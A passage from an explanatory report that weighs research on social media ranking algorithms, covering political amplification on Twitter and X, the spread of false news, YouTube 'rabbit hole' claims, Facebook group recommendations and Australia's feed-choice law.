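| Guess and colleagues | Facebook's and Instagram's ranking off | 3 months | None detected | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | 3 months | None detected | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations to the right | None detected |
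| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking off | 7 weeks | None detected | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts on X moved down or added | 1 week | Not tested | 2 to 2.5 degrees |
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided video suggestions | 15 to 30 minutes | None detected | None detected |

The length of exposure matters, since half an hour is very little compared with years of daily use. But it can't fully explain the different results, because one week on X changed people's feelings and three months on Facebook did not.

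The platforms differ more. About 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020 was political, compared with about half of the content in the feeds that Gauthier's team collected from X. A change to the ranking of political posts can therefore affect much more of what users see on X. Piccardi's team also excluded people who saw hardly any politics. Neither result from X should be applied to an ordinary Facebook user whose feed is mainly family photographs.

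The outcomes measured also differ. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that views on current events are easier to change than party loyalty or dislike of opponents, which would explain why their participants' opinions changed but their feelings did not. Most people have known for years what they think of the Democratic Party, but in the summer of 2023 fewer had a settled opinion of the criminal investigations into a former president.

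Some of the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X is at the limit of what Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, Piccardi's effect of 2.11 degrees is about 0.11 standard deviations, which the Facebook study could have missed. Together, the experiments are consistent with small effects of ranking on most platforms, but they make a large effect on the average user within a few months unlikely.

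None of these experiments could detect an effect on society as a whole. If a ranker rewards angry posts, a senator who notices may become angrier online, in speeches and on television. People with ranked feeds and people with chronological ones both hear the speeches, and both groups may come to dislike the other party more. An experiment that only compares the two groups would record no effect. The same applies if a participant's friends become more hostile because of their own feeds. Social media might have affected older Americans by this indirect route, which individual experiments can neither confirm nor rule out. Indirect effects could also help explain why leaving Facebook has changed some political attitudes when a chronological feed did not, although people who leave lose much more than the ranking.

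Comparing places can capture part of such an effect. When Lelkes and colleagues compared counties, their estimate included any hostility that people with broadband passed on to neighbours without it. It missed changes in national politics and national television, because these reached every county. Even a local comparison is hard to make for ranked feeds, because Twitter and Instagram moved most of their users to ranking within a few months in 2016, leaving no comparable region without it.

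## Amplification of political, emotional and false content

Ranking can make politicians angrier only if it gives angry posts more reach than they would otherwise have had. In 2016 and 2017, critics believed that ranking amplified outrage, politically extreme content and false news. Their evidence came mostly from counts of shares and retweets, which measure how often people pass posts on but not how much reach ranking adds.

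### Measuring reach against a baseline

Amplification is the extra reach that ranking gives to content, compared with a stated baseline. Suppose a senator's posts reach 3% of the users who have ranked feeds and 2% of those who have chronological ones:

amplification = (3% / 2% − 1) × 100% = 50%

A result of 0% means ranking made no difference to the senator's reach, 100% means ranking doubled it, and a negative number means ranking reduced it.

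The figure means little without its baseline, which is the reach an account would have in a chronological feed. That feed favours people who post often, so someone who posts forty times a day may already reach most of their followers. Ranking might then amplify them very little, but they could still reach far more people than a colleague who posts less and is amplified by 200%.

Posts also spread because people share them. If 50 people share a post and each has 100 followers, it can reach up to 5,000 more people without any ranking. Its amplification is 0% if it reaches the same proportion of users with a ranked feed as of users with an unranked one, however many people see it. In practice, sharing and ranking affect each other, because people can share only what they see, and rankers favour posts that they predict people will share.

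### Politicians on Twitter

The holdout group that Twitter had kept on a chronological timeline since 2016 allowed Huszár and colleagues to measure amplification directly. They counted a tweet as reaching someone if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For each day and country, they then counted how many different people a set of tweets had reached in each group. The ranked group was four times as large as the holdout group, so the calculation was:

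amplification = (people reached in ranked group / (4 × people reached in holdout group) − 1) × 100%

If a party's tweets reached 12,000 people in the ranked group and 2,000 in the holdout group, which was a quarter of the size, the amplification would be 12,000/(4 × 2,000) − 1, or 50%. (The full formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Someone who saw ten of the party's tweets in a day counted once.

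The researchers identified 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They analysed what these politicians wrote between 1 April and 15 August 2020, including replies but not plain retweets of other people.

Ranking amplified tweets from every party, in some cases by more than 200%. But many kinds of tweet could have reached more people, because users spent more time on the ranked timeline and it showed them tweets from accounts they didn't follow. The increase by itself therefore doesn't show that the software favoured politics, and the differences between parties are more informative.

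In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, at 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom, at 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Canada, this means ranking multiplied the Conservatives' daily audience by 2.67 and the Liberals' by 1.43. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant.

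Being in government does not explain the pattern, because the Conservatives governed in the United Kingdom and were in opposition in Canada. Leaving out prime ministers and other senior members of government also made little difference.

The result did not hold for individual politicians. Ranking amplified some by up to 400% and reduced the reach of others, but a politician's amplification had no statistically significant link to their party.

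The two findings are compatible because politicians' audiences overlap. For example, two parties might have two politicians each, with every politician reaching 100 people in the chronological group and 200 in a ranked group of the same size. Each politician's amplification is then 100%. If the first party's politicians reach entirely different people on chronological timelines but have 100 people in common on ranked ones, the party's reach grows from 200 people to 300, an amplification of 50%. If the second party's politicians have no one in common on either kind of timeline, its reach grows from 200 people to 400, an amplification of 100%.

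Huszár and colleagues therefore showed that ranking gave the tweets of most right-wing parties a wider combined audience, but not that a typical right-wing politician gained more than a typical left-wing one, which is how many people would understand the claim that Twitter's algorithm favoured the right.

### News sources and political extremes

Legislators write only a small part of the political material on Twitter, so the researchers also examined tweets from any user with links to American news outlets, excluding subjects such as sport and recipes. They classified the outlets from left to right using ratings by AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. The AllSides ratings covered about 100 million tweets and the Ad Fontes ratings about 89 million.

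With the AllSides ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left (12%). With the Ad Fontes ratings, amplification was relatively low for the partisan left (10.5%), and neutral outlets also gained less than most others. The two organisations mostly agree about outlets on the right, but Ad Fontes tends to rate left-leaning outlets as more neutral than AllSides does. Any claim about left and right therefore depends partly on whose ratings are used. The lower amplification of sources near the middle is a more robust result because it appears with both sets of ratings.

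Amplification also differed greatly between individual outlets, which the averages don't show. Ranking amplified Vox by 16% and reduced the reach of BuzzFeed News by 2%, although AllSides placed both on the left. On the right, Fox News and the New York Post gained more than similar outlets, while Breitbart, a more combative site, gained less.

In France, Germany and Spain, ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties, such as La France insoumise and Alternative für Deutschland, less than it amplified moderate parties in the same country. This finding contradicted the common belief that ranking favours extreme parties.

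This is good evidence against the claim that Twitter's ranker favoured extreme parties, but a politician's party is a poor guide to the tone of a tweet, because politicians of any party can post insults or routine announcements. The study also did not measure false news or abuse. The researchers had planned to test both, but in June 2020 they prioritised political content because they could get better outside data on it.

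### What the Twitter results leave uncertain

Retweets carried some of the effect of ranking into the holdout group. Suppose that, without contact between the groups, a party would reach 3% of ranked users and 1.5% of chronological users, an amplification of 100%. If retweets from ranked users raise the second figure to 2%, the measured amplification falls to 50%.

Other features of the experiment also made the groups more alike. Twitter personalised search results, notifications and suggestions of whom to follow in both groups. People in the ranked group could temporarily switch to newest-first order and still count as ranked users. The effect on comparisons between parties is less clear. If one party's supporters retweet more, more of the reach it gains from ranking spills into the holdout group, and its amplification looks smaller than it is.

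The tweets date from 2020, so the results can't show whether the ranker had the same bias during the votes of 2016. Huszár and colleagues also did not establish why the right gained more, though they mention that parties use Twitter differently. Right-wing politicians may have drawn more of the engagement that the ranker predicted, from supporters or from opponents writing angry replies. The model might also have ranked their tweets higher for reasons that had little to do with users' behaviour.

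In its statement on the study, Twitter accepted that its ranking algorithm amplified some political content more than other content, but considered this a problem only if it resulted from how the algorithm was built rather than how people interacted with it. These causes are not clearly separate. If a party gains because its tweets provoke replies, users wrote the replies, but the company decided how much a reply should count.

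All six researchers had worked for Twitter, one of them as a paid consultant, and the company had to approve publication. They report that the company's reviewers asked for no changes. The result was also awkward for Twitter, so there is little reason to suspect that the company shaped the findings in its favour.

### How people spread emotional and false posts

While this experiment was running without the public's knowledge, other researchers were studying what people shared. Three of their studies became standard evidence in the debate about algorithms, although none isolated the effect of algorithmic ranking.

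In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), William Brady, Julian Wills and colleagues analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that express both a moral judgement and a feeling, such as words for shame or contempt. Each extra word of this kind was associated with about 20% more retweets. The tweets spread much more among people with similar politics than between people with opposing politics.

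The category includes admiration as well as condemnation, so the result is not specifically about outrage. Retweet counts also depend on both how many people saw a tweet and how likely each of them was to share it. If Twitter had shown emotional tweets to more people, those tweets would have been retweeted more even if nobody was more inclined to share them. Brady and colleagues controlled for each author's follower count but had no record of who saw each tweet.

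Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn questioned the finding itself in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021). They found no consistent pattern across several other sets of tweets, and showed that a meaningless count of the letters X, Y and Z in a tweet could appear to predict retweets. Brady and Jay Van Bavel then pooled the available studies and still found a positive association, though smaller than 20%. Moral emotion probably helps political tweets spread, by an amount that varies with the subject and the sample.

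In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral followed about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people. Each chain carried a story that fact-checkers had rated true or false. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The difference remained when the researchers removed automated accounts, so they attributed it to human choices. False stories were also more novel, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust.

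A ranker can't explain most of this, because Twitter used a chronological timeline for nearly ten of the years the study covers. The study is better evidence that false stories can spread faster than true ones without a ranker. It doesn't show whether ranking later widened the gap, since it didn't compare users with different timelines. The true stories in the sample were also unusual, because fact-checkers mostly examine claims that someone doubts. Ordinary accurate reports, such as election results or train timetables, were rarely included.

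In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (2017), Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow estimated how often people read false stories about the American election. They examined 156 articles that fact-checkers had identified as false. Facebook users had shared the 115 articles favouring Trump about 30 million times and the 41 favouring Clinton about 7.6 million times. Assuming 20 readings per share, Allcott and Gentzkow estimated about 760 million readings, or roughly three per American adult.

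They also surveyed about 1,200 people after the election. People's memories of headlines are unreliable, so the survey mixed false headlines that had circulated with others that the researchers had invented. About 15% of respondents recalled seeing a given circulated headline, and 14% recalled a given invented one. The small difference suggests that the average adult saw and remembered about one of the false articles, or perhaps several. If an article persuaded people about as well as a television advertisement, the articles in the collection would have shifted the vote by only hundredths of a percentage point.

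Social media supplied about 42% of visits to sites that published false stories, compared with 10% of visits to leading news sites. But the 42% includes visits through links that friends or followed Pages posted, as well as links that Facebook's ranker had moved up. Allcott and Gentzkow could not tell how many visits depended on the ranking, because nobody outside Facebook knew how many people would have seen the same links in a chronological feed.

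### From sharing to ranking

Many critics concluded from such findings that a ranker built to maximise engagement must promote outrage. That conclusion depends on several further steps, some better supported than others.

Engagement-optimised recommendation amplifies provocative posts only if people engage with them more than with the alternatives, which seems to be true in politics. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an analysis of millions of posts by members of Congress, in which attacks on the other party drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. Outside politics, provocative posts compete with content such as wedding photographs and jokes, which also draw a lot of engagement.

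This pattern may not hold for every user, because the ranking is personalised. A ranker predicts what each person will do, so someone who always scrolls past political quarrels should see fewer of them, even if the average user engages with them. Someone who often joins in should see more.

A great deal also depends on how the company weighs different kinds of engagement. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of liking an angry post and a 1% chance of replying to it. For a friend's holiday photograph, the chances are 10% and 0.2%. If a like is worth one point and a reply w points, the predicted scores are:

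angry post = 0.02 + 0.01w

photograph = 0.10 + 0.002w

The photograph ranks higher until w reaches 10, where the scores are equal, and the angry post ranks higher after that. With a weight of 27, the highest that Epstein and colleagues report for replies on X, the angry post scores 0.29 and the photograph about 0.15, although nothing about the user has changed. Facebook's decision to give emoji reactions five times the weight of a like could move posts in the same way.

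Finally, a ranked feed amplifies outrage only if it contains more than a chronological feed would. Chronological feeds already contain plenty, because people who argue constantly post often. Milli and colleagues still found that anger was somewhat more common among political tweets in Twitter's ranked timeline than in its chronological one, and Guess and colleagues found more uncivil posts in Facebook's ranked feed.

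The evidence that ranking by engagement amplifies false news is weaker. In the same Facebook experiment, the ranked feed contained fewer posts from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 election may explain this better than predicted engagement does. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) found that Twitter's ranked timeline contained less news than the chronological one, but of better quality. People may retweet false stories more readily, as Vosoughi and colleagues found, but ranking by engagement does not necessarily amplify those stories, because a platform can demote unreliable sources or rank many of the stories below more popular posts.

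The 2026 study of X by Epstein and colleagues is most relevant to the middle steps, because it identified the heavy weight given to replies as the likely reason users saw posts that conflicted with their values. Ziv Epstein described the process to Gault (2026), for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, as a "feedback loop of outrage baiting", in which someone replies to a post that angers them and the ranker then shows them more posts of that kind.

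The evidence for this loop is incomplete. The researchers compared posts with people's values on 19 items, such as tolerance and dominance. A post can conflict with someone's values without provoking them, so "ragebait" describes the researchers' interpretation more than what they measured. They call for an experimental test, which could remove predicted replies from the score for a random group of users.

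The pattern was clearest among Democrats, and Epstein told Gault that he did not know why. X may have more right-wing content, or Democrats may be more inclined to reply to posts they dislike. Either could produce the pattern without any rule about party in the software.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the platform had since adjusted its ranker and cut recommendations of provocative posts roughly tenfold, according to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), a Chinese report based on Engadget's coverage. X had not yet formally responded to the study. If Bier is right, the company could reduce the problem without abandoning ranking, which suggests that the choice of signals and weights matters more than the use of predictions itself.

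### Australia's choice of feeds

A new Australian law may allow a comparison on a much larger scale. On 25 November 2026, Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill, which requires platforms to let users turn algorithms off (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The government calls this part of the law "My Feed, My Way". Under the draft it released in September, platforms would notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026, *My feed, My Way*). People over 16 could keep personalised recommendations or see posts from the friends and creators they follow.

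The vote did not change anyone's feed immediately. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains that the vote gave the communications minister power to decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work. The government is consulting on those rules and has announced a 12-month transition for the wider duty of care. Several platforms already have a feed of followed accounts, but some return users to recommendations on the next visit, which the new law is meant to prevent.

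It is also unclear whether the alternative will be chronological. The Nightly's *Social media laws* called it chronological when the bill was in draft, but GeekRadar notes that the government's description specifies which accounts the posts come from but not their order. If a platform still ranks those posts by predicted engagement, an angry post from a followed politician could stay at the top, and a comparison would measure only the effect of removing strangers' posts.

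Even when a platform offers a chronological feed, the people who choose it will differ from those who don't. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could. That minority may already follow calmer accounts than everyone else.

Platforms could largely solve this by sending the notification to randomly chosen users a few weeks before everyone else. Researchers could then compare the early group with the rest, regardless of what each person chose. The government's announcement doesn't mention this. Without a staggered rollout, researchers could compare Australia with a similar country, such as New Zealand, before and after the change, though other events could affect the two countries differently.

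Low take-up would make either comparison difficult. If one in five people switched and the change reduced their anger by 0.1 standard deviations, the average across all users would fall by only 0.02. Researchers would need very large samples to detect that, and they would probably need the platforms' own records to see which posts had lost reach.

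## Recommendation of extremist, hateful and disturbing material

Critics of YouTube and Facebook worried about how people reached extreme material as well as how far it spread. They said someone could start with an ordinary campaign video, follow one recommendation after another and end up watching Holocaust denial. This became known as the "rabbit hole".

### The step-by-step claim and three weaker ones

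*All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine* (Lewis, 2020) questions the theory that YouTube nudges people towards more and more extreme content to keep them watching. In politics, according to this theory, the nudging can lead them to conspiracy theories or white supremacist propaganda.

The theory is true only if suggestions tend to be more extreme than the videos they follow, and if people watch more extreme material than they would have without the suggestions. If people would have searched for the same material anyway, the recommender only made it easier to find.

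Much of the evidence in the debate supports something weaker:

- The recommender shows extremist material to some users.
- It shows such material to people who have not looked for it.
- Recommended material changes what people believe.

Suppose someone watches a factual video about the flu vaccine, and YouTube then suggests one claiming that vaccines are a plot. It is fair to complain that YouTube recommended a conspiracy theory the person didn't ask for, but this becomes a rabbit hole only if they click and later suggestions are more extreme. Even then, they may watch out of curiosity and still get vaccinated. Liu and colleagues tested beliefs in experiments on an imitation of YouTube, whereas nearly all the evidence below is about what people saw.

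### Facebook's recommendations of extremist groups

In 2016, an internal Facebook presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company, found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups, according to *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020). The groups were full of racist, conspiratorial and pro-Russian posts, and a small number of hyperactive users had a disproportionate influence on them. The presentation attributed "64% of all extremist group joins" to Facebook's recommendation tools, mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

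The 64% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all group joins came from recommendations. If 1,000 of 100,000 joins were to extremist groups, recommendations would account for 640 of those 1,000, and other routes, such as searches and invitations from friends, for 360.

| Share of all joins due to recommendations | Extremist share of recommended joins | Extremist share of other joins |
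|---|---|---|
| 70% | 640 of 70,000 (0.91%) | 360 of 30,000 (1.20%) |
| 64% | 640 of 64,000 (1.00%) | 360 of 36,000 (1.00%) |
| 30% | 640 of 30,000 (2.13%) | 360 of 70,000 (0.51%) |

Extremist groups gain slightly less from recommendations than the average group if recommendations drive 70% of joins to all groups, but more than twice as much if they drive 30%. The actual share is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the tools favoured extremist groups or recommended every kind of group heavily.

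Facebook had a problem in either case, because its software was bringing people into these groups and it could have left the groups out of its suggestions. Joining also has lasting effects, since a group's posts can then appear in the member's feed. But the figure doesn't show how many of the 640 would have joined anyway, since some might have found the group later through a friend. To measure that, Facebook would have needed to compare them with users who received no group recommendations.

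A Facebook spokeswoman told the newspaper that the company had learned a lot since 2016 and had strengthened its policies. Facebook declined to say what it had done about the problem described in the presentation. Rosen (2020) replied in *Investments to Fight Polarization* that Facebook stopped recommending groups that repeatedly broke its rules or shared stories its fact-checkers had rated false. He didn't mention the 64% figure. A group can be extremist without breaking a rule, so the policy may not have covered all the groups Lee had counted.

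### Chaslot's crawls of YouTube

Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, tried to measure them from outside the company. His program searched for a phrase, noted the video that YouTube listed as "up next", followed it, and repeated this thousands of times. The program had no viewing history, so the results did not reflect any particular person's tastes.

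Between August and November 2016 the program collected about 8,000 videos, half from searches for "Trump" and half from searches for "Clinton". Reporters at The Guardian found that the videos were about six times as likely to be against Clinton as against Trump, whichever name the search had used. Dozens made wild allegations, for example that Clinton had syphilis or was involved in murders. *Analyzing Right-wing YouTube Channels* (2018) notes that the channel of Alex Jones, founder of the conspiracy website InfoWars, was among the most recommended in the collection.

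Chaslot's software gave similar results on other subjects. *Youtube and alternative facts* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2017) reports that 70% of the videos recommended after a video about climate change called climate change a hoax.

His team repeated the exercise before the French presidential election of 2017 and described its method in an article republished by MediaShift (2017). Every day, the program searched for each of the 11 candidates and followed the top three recommendations to a depth of six. If it followed three recommendations from every video, one search would have covered up to 1,092 recommendations. Over two weeks, it gathered 1,542 different videos that YouTube recommended often. Three candidates accounted for nearly 60% of the mentions of candidates in the videos' titles: Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left, Marine Le Pen on the far right, and François Asselineau,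 who wanted France to leave the European Union and had less than 1% support in the polls.

Google said it strongly disagreed with the research on the American election and criticised its method. According to The Daily Dot, YouTube also said it had given more weight to satisfaction since 2016. That reply described the ranker's goal rather than its actual recommendations, which the crawls had recorded. YouTube had the data to show whether real users received similar recommendations, but didn't publish it.

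The crawls had no comparison, so they can't show whether the recommender favoured these videos or YouTube just had many popular ones of that kind. If Asselineau's supporters uploaded and watched far more videos than other voters did, even a recommender that treated all candidates alike might suggest him often. A video with a candidate's name in its title may also be an attack on that candidate. No real person follows hundreds of recommendations from a single search. The crawls are good evidence that YouTube recommended false and extreme videos in 2016 to an account that had shown no interest in them, but they provide little evidence about how many people watched those videos as a result.

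### Tufekci's argument

Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci published the best-known version of the rabbit-hole theory in The New York Times in March 2018. While watching Trump rallies on YouTube in 2016, she noticed that the site began to suggest and automatically play white supremacist videos. She then opened another account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders. According to Boing Boing (2018), YouTube soon showed that account videos claiming that the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001.

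YouTube's recommendations seemed to become more extreme outside politics too. Vox's *Why online politics gets so extreme so fast* (2018) quotes Zeynep Tufekci's examples of videos about vegetarianism leading to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging leading to videos about ultramarathons. In her explanation, people are drawn to something a little more extreme than what they started with, the ranker learns to offer it, and their tastes adjust so that they want something stronger still. *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (Ingram, 2018) reports that she compared YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food and says it is only giving customers what they want.

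The mechanism is plausible, but as Morris (2018) pointed out in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, her evidence for it was informal. Someone who sees a Holocaust denier among twenty suggestions will remember that one and may forget the nineteen ordinary campaign speeches. Her examples from outside politics also fit a milder explanation, that the recommender moves from general videos to specialised ones with keen audiences. A video on ultramarathons is more specialised than one on jogging, but a third suggestion would not necessarily be more demanding still. Testing her argument about changing tastes requires records of the same people over time, which she did not have.

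### The children's videos of November 2017

On 7 November 2017, the writer and artist James Bridle drew attention to disturbing videos that used characters from children's television. In one, a dentist tortured Peppa Pig. In others, she ate her father or drank bleach. *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (Bridle, 2017) described an industry around such material, in which producers, some apparently using automated tools, combined popular characters, nursery rhymes and toy brands in many variations. They filled titles with these keywords so that the videos would appear in search results, suggested videos and autoplay.

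Disturbing children's videos were a different problem from gradual radicalisation, because a three-year-old can go from an official Peppa Pig cartoon to a violent imitation in one step, having hardly sought out either. Bridle's essay also suggests that recommenders affect what people produce, because a video can earn money if its keywords place it next to a popular one. A study limited to how software ranks existing videos would miss this effect.

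Bridle did not measure how often recommendations led to the violent videos, and found a strange one near the top of search results. View counts are also unreliable, because automated accounts probably supplied many of the views. One channel with many unsettling videos had only 170 subscribers, but Toy Freaks, which showed a father's young daughters vomiting and in pain, was the 68th most popular channel on YouTube.

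YouTube acted within weeks. *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* (Wright, 2017) reported that the company had closed more than 50 channels in a week and had removed advertisements from 3.5 million videos since June. It also turned off comments on videos of children that attracted sexual or predatory remarks. YouTube eventually removed more than 150,000 videos, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Details Its Efforts To Remove More Than 150,000 Inappropriate Children’s Videos* (2017). These steps reduced the supply of such videos and the money they could earn, but Wright's announcement mentioned no change to how YouTube chose its recommendations.

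### Evidence from comments

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues later tried to follow real users. For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), they collected more than 72 million comments on videos from 349 channels. They sorted the channels into mainstream and alternative media, the "Intellectual Dark Web" (academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ), the "Alt-lite" (activists who flirt with white supremacist ideas but deny supporting them) and the "Alt-right" (open white supremacists).

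Some users moved towards more extreme videos. Of those who commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos in 2017, about 12% commented on an Alt-right video in 2018, compared with about 5% of those who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40% of users who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had previously commented only on videos from the two milder communities. The comments were mostly supportive. Of 900 that the researchers checked by hand, only 5 criticised the video.

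This is the best evidence that people in 2016 and 2017 took the route the theory describes, but it doesn't show that the recommender caused this. Hosts in these communities appeared on one another's shows, so viewers could follow a guest from one channel to the next without the recommender. Joe Rogan, for example, interviewed Carl Benjamin, who later debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer. CJR's *YouTube’s secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018) describes Rebecca Lewis's study of 65 such political influencers, whose links with one another let audiences gradually come to trust more extreme positions.

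Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also collected recommendations between May and July 2019, when YouTube recommended channels as well as individual videos, and simulated a user clicking through them at random. The simulated user started from an Alt-lite channel and, when following channel recommendations, came across an Alt-right channel within five steps about 4% of the time. With video recommendations, the figure was about 0.05%, even though the simulation left out all recommendations leading to channels outside the study, which were more than three-quarters of the total. Like Chaslot's program, the simulation did not account for personalisation.

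### Evidence from browsing records

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used browsing records to study what people watched and how they reached it. A research company recorded the desktop browsing of a panel of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019, a period that includes the years in which Chaslot and Tufekci made their observations. The researchers gave political labels to 974 channels, including an "anti-woke" category defined by its opposition to progressive politics.

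About 0.05% of users got most of their YouTube news from far-right channels in a typical month, and the number declined slightly after peaking at the end of 2016. But those who stayed watched more, and the far right's share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019.

The researchers also recorded which page people had visited just before each video:

| Type of channel | Another YouTube video | YouTube's homepage | A site outside YouTube |
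|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 40% | 11% | 34% |
| Centre | 32% | 9% | 40% |
| Anti-woke | 39% | 12% | 36% |
| Right | 38% | 7% | 40% |
| Far right | 36% | 8% | 41% |

The table compares far-right viewing with other political viewing, a comparison that is missing for Facebook's 64%. At most 44% of far-right viewing could have come from suggestions beside a video or on the homepage, and the figures for the left (51%) and centre (41%) were similar. Recommendations therefore brought viewers to far-right channels about as much as to other political channels.

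The same test weakens a figure from the Mozilla Foundation, which asked volunteers to report videos they regretted watching. The *YouTube Regrets Report* found that 71% of these reports concerned recommended videos. But YouTube's product chief had said in 2018 that recommendations produced at least 70% of viewing time, so 71% is about what one would expect if recommended videos were no worse than others. The comparison is rough because one figure counts reports and the other measures time. Mozilla also found that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. This is more informative, though the difference may partly arise because people tend to like what they have chosen themselves.

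Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that far-right videos did not become more common as a YouTube session went on, as they should have if each suggestion were slightly more extreme than the last. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right ones were slightly more common near the start. Far-right viewers were also about three times as likely as other YouTube users to visit far-right websites, which suggests that many already had a taste for far-right material when they came to YouTube.

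These records do not include phones or show which suggestions people ignored. A recommender could also influence people slowly, by changing their homepages over several months, which a test within sessions would miss. Monthly records provide a partial check on this. In an average month, 2% of the anti-woke audience moved to mainly far-right channels, while 6% of the far-right audience moved the other way. The anti-woke audience was larger, so the numbers of people moving in each direction may have been closer than these percentages suggest.

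### Why crawls and browsing records disagree

A crawl and a browsing record can give very different results for the same recommender. Suppose that 5 of every 100 suggestions beside political videos are extremist. A program that clicks ten suggestions at random has a 40% chance of reaching an extremist video (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If real viewers skip nine in ten of the extremist suggestions, so that only 0.5% of their clicks lead to extremist videos, and they click three times per visit, only about 1.5% of their visits include one.

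The first number is useful for judging what YouTube offers, and the second for judging what people watch. Neither shows what people would have watched without the recommender. If 5% of its suggestions are extremist, but 15% of the videos a user would otherwise have chosen are extremist, the recommender makes that user's viewing milder.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to measure this difference. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users from 2021 and 2022, 93 of whom had watched mainly far-right news. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real user had watched. The others followed YouTube's suggestions, choosing either the top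 one beside each video, a random one beside it, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers calculated:

gap = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

Under all three rules, the accounts that followed YouTube's suggestions watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those the real people had watched. The difference was small for users with moderate tastes and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Within 30 videos, far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the list beside each video, but they lasted longer on the homepage.

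This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pushing its most partisan viewers further in those years. But the real users' histories already included videos that YouTube had recommended to them, so the study compares following the recommender with using YouTube normally, not YouTube with and without a recommender. If earlier recommendations had helped to form a user's tastes, the calculation would count those tastes as the user's own.

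### YouTube's changes in 2019

In late January 2019, YouTube announced that it would use a new algorithm to identify conspiracy videos and stop recommending them (Hale, 2019). Chaslot called the decision a "historic victory" that would save thousands of people from rabbit holes. According to Mozilla, YouTube later acknowledged that its recommender had been suggesting "borderline" content, meaning material close to breaking its rules.

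The change makes it hard to use later studies as evidence about 2016 and 2017. Audits after 2019 should find little evidence of the recommender leading people to extremes, whether YouTube fixed the problem or it never existed. The counterfactual accounts and the simulated clicks of mid-2019 can't distinguish between the two cases. A study by Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev, reported in December 2019, can't either, though it concluded that YouTube's algorithm "actively discourages" visits to extremist content (Tubefilter, 2019).

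For the earlier period, Chaslot's crawls support the claim that YouTube recommended such material to people who hadn't sought it. The comments show that some users moved towards the Alt-right, but the browsing records suggest that recommendations were not the main reason. A strong effect of recommendations on a small number of susceptible people would fit all three findings, because it would hardly change the averages.

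Unsought recommendations also continued after 2019. In tests described in ISD's *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2024), YouTube recommended non-extremist religious videos, nearly all Christian, to accounts that had shown no interest in religion. In *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix its Extremism Problem*, Ballard (2023) accepts that the company may have largely dealt with rabbit holes, but warns that extreme videos still spread from YouTube through messaging apps and other platforms, particularly in languages other than English.

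### Facebook in Myanmar

The most serious accusation against a recommender in these years concerns the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign of killing and burning in Rakhine State, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where most users knew little of the internet beyond Facebook. It also found that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively.

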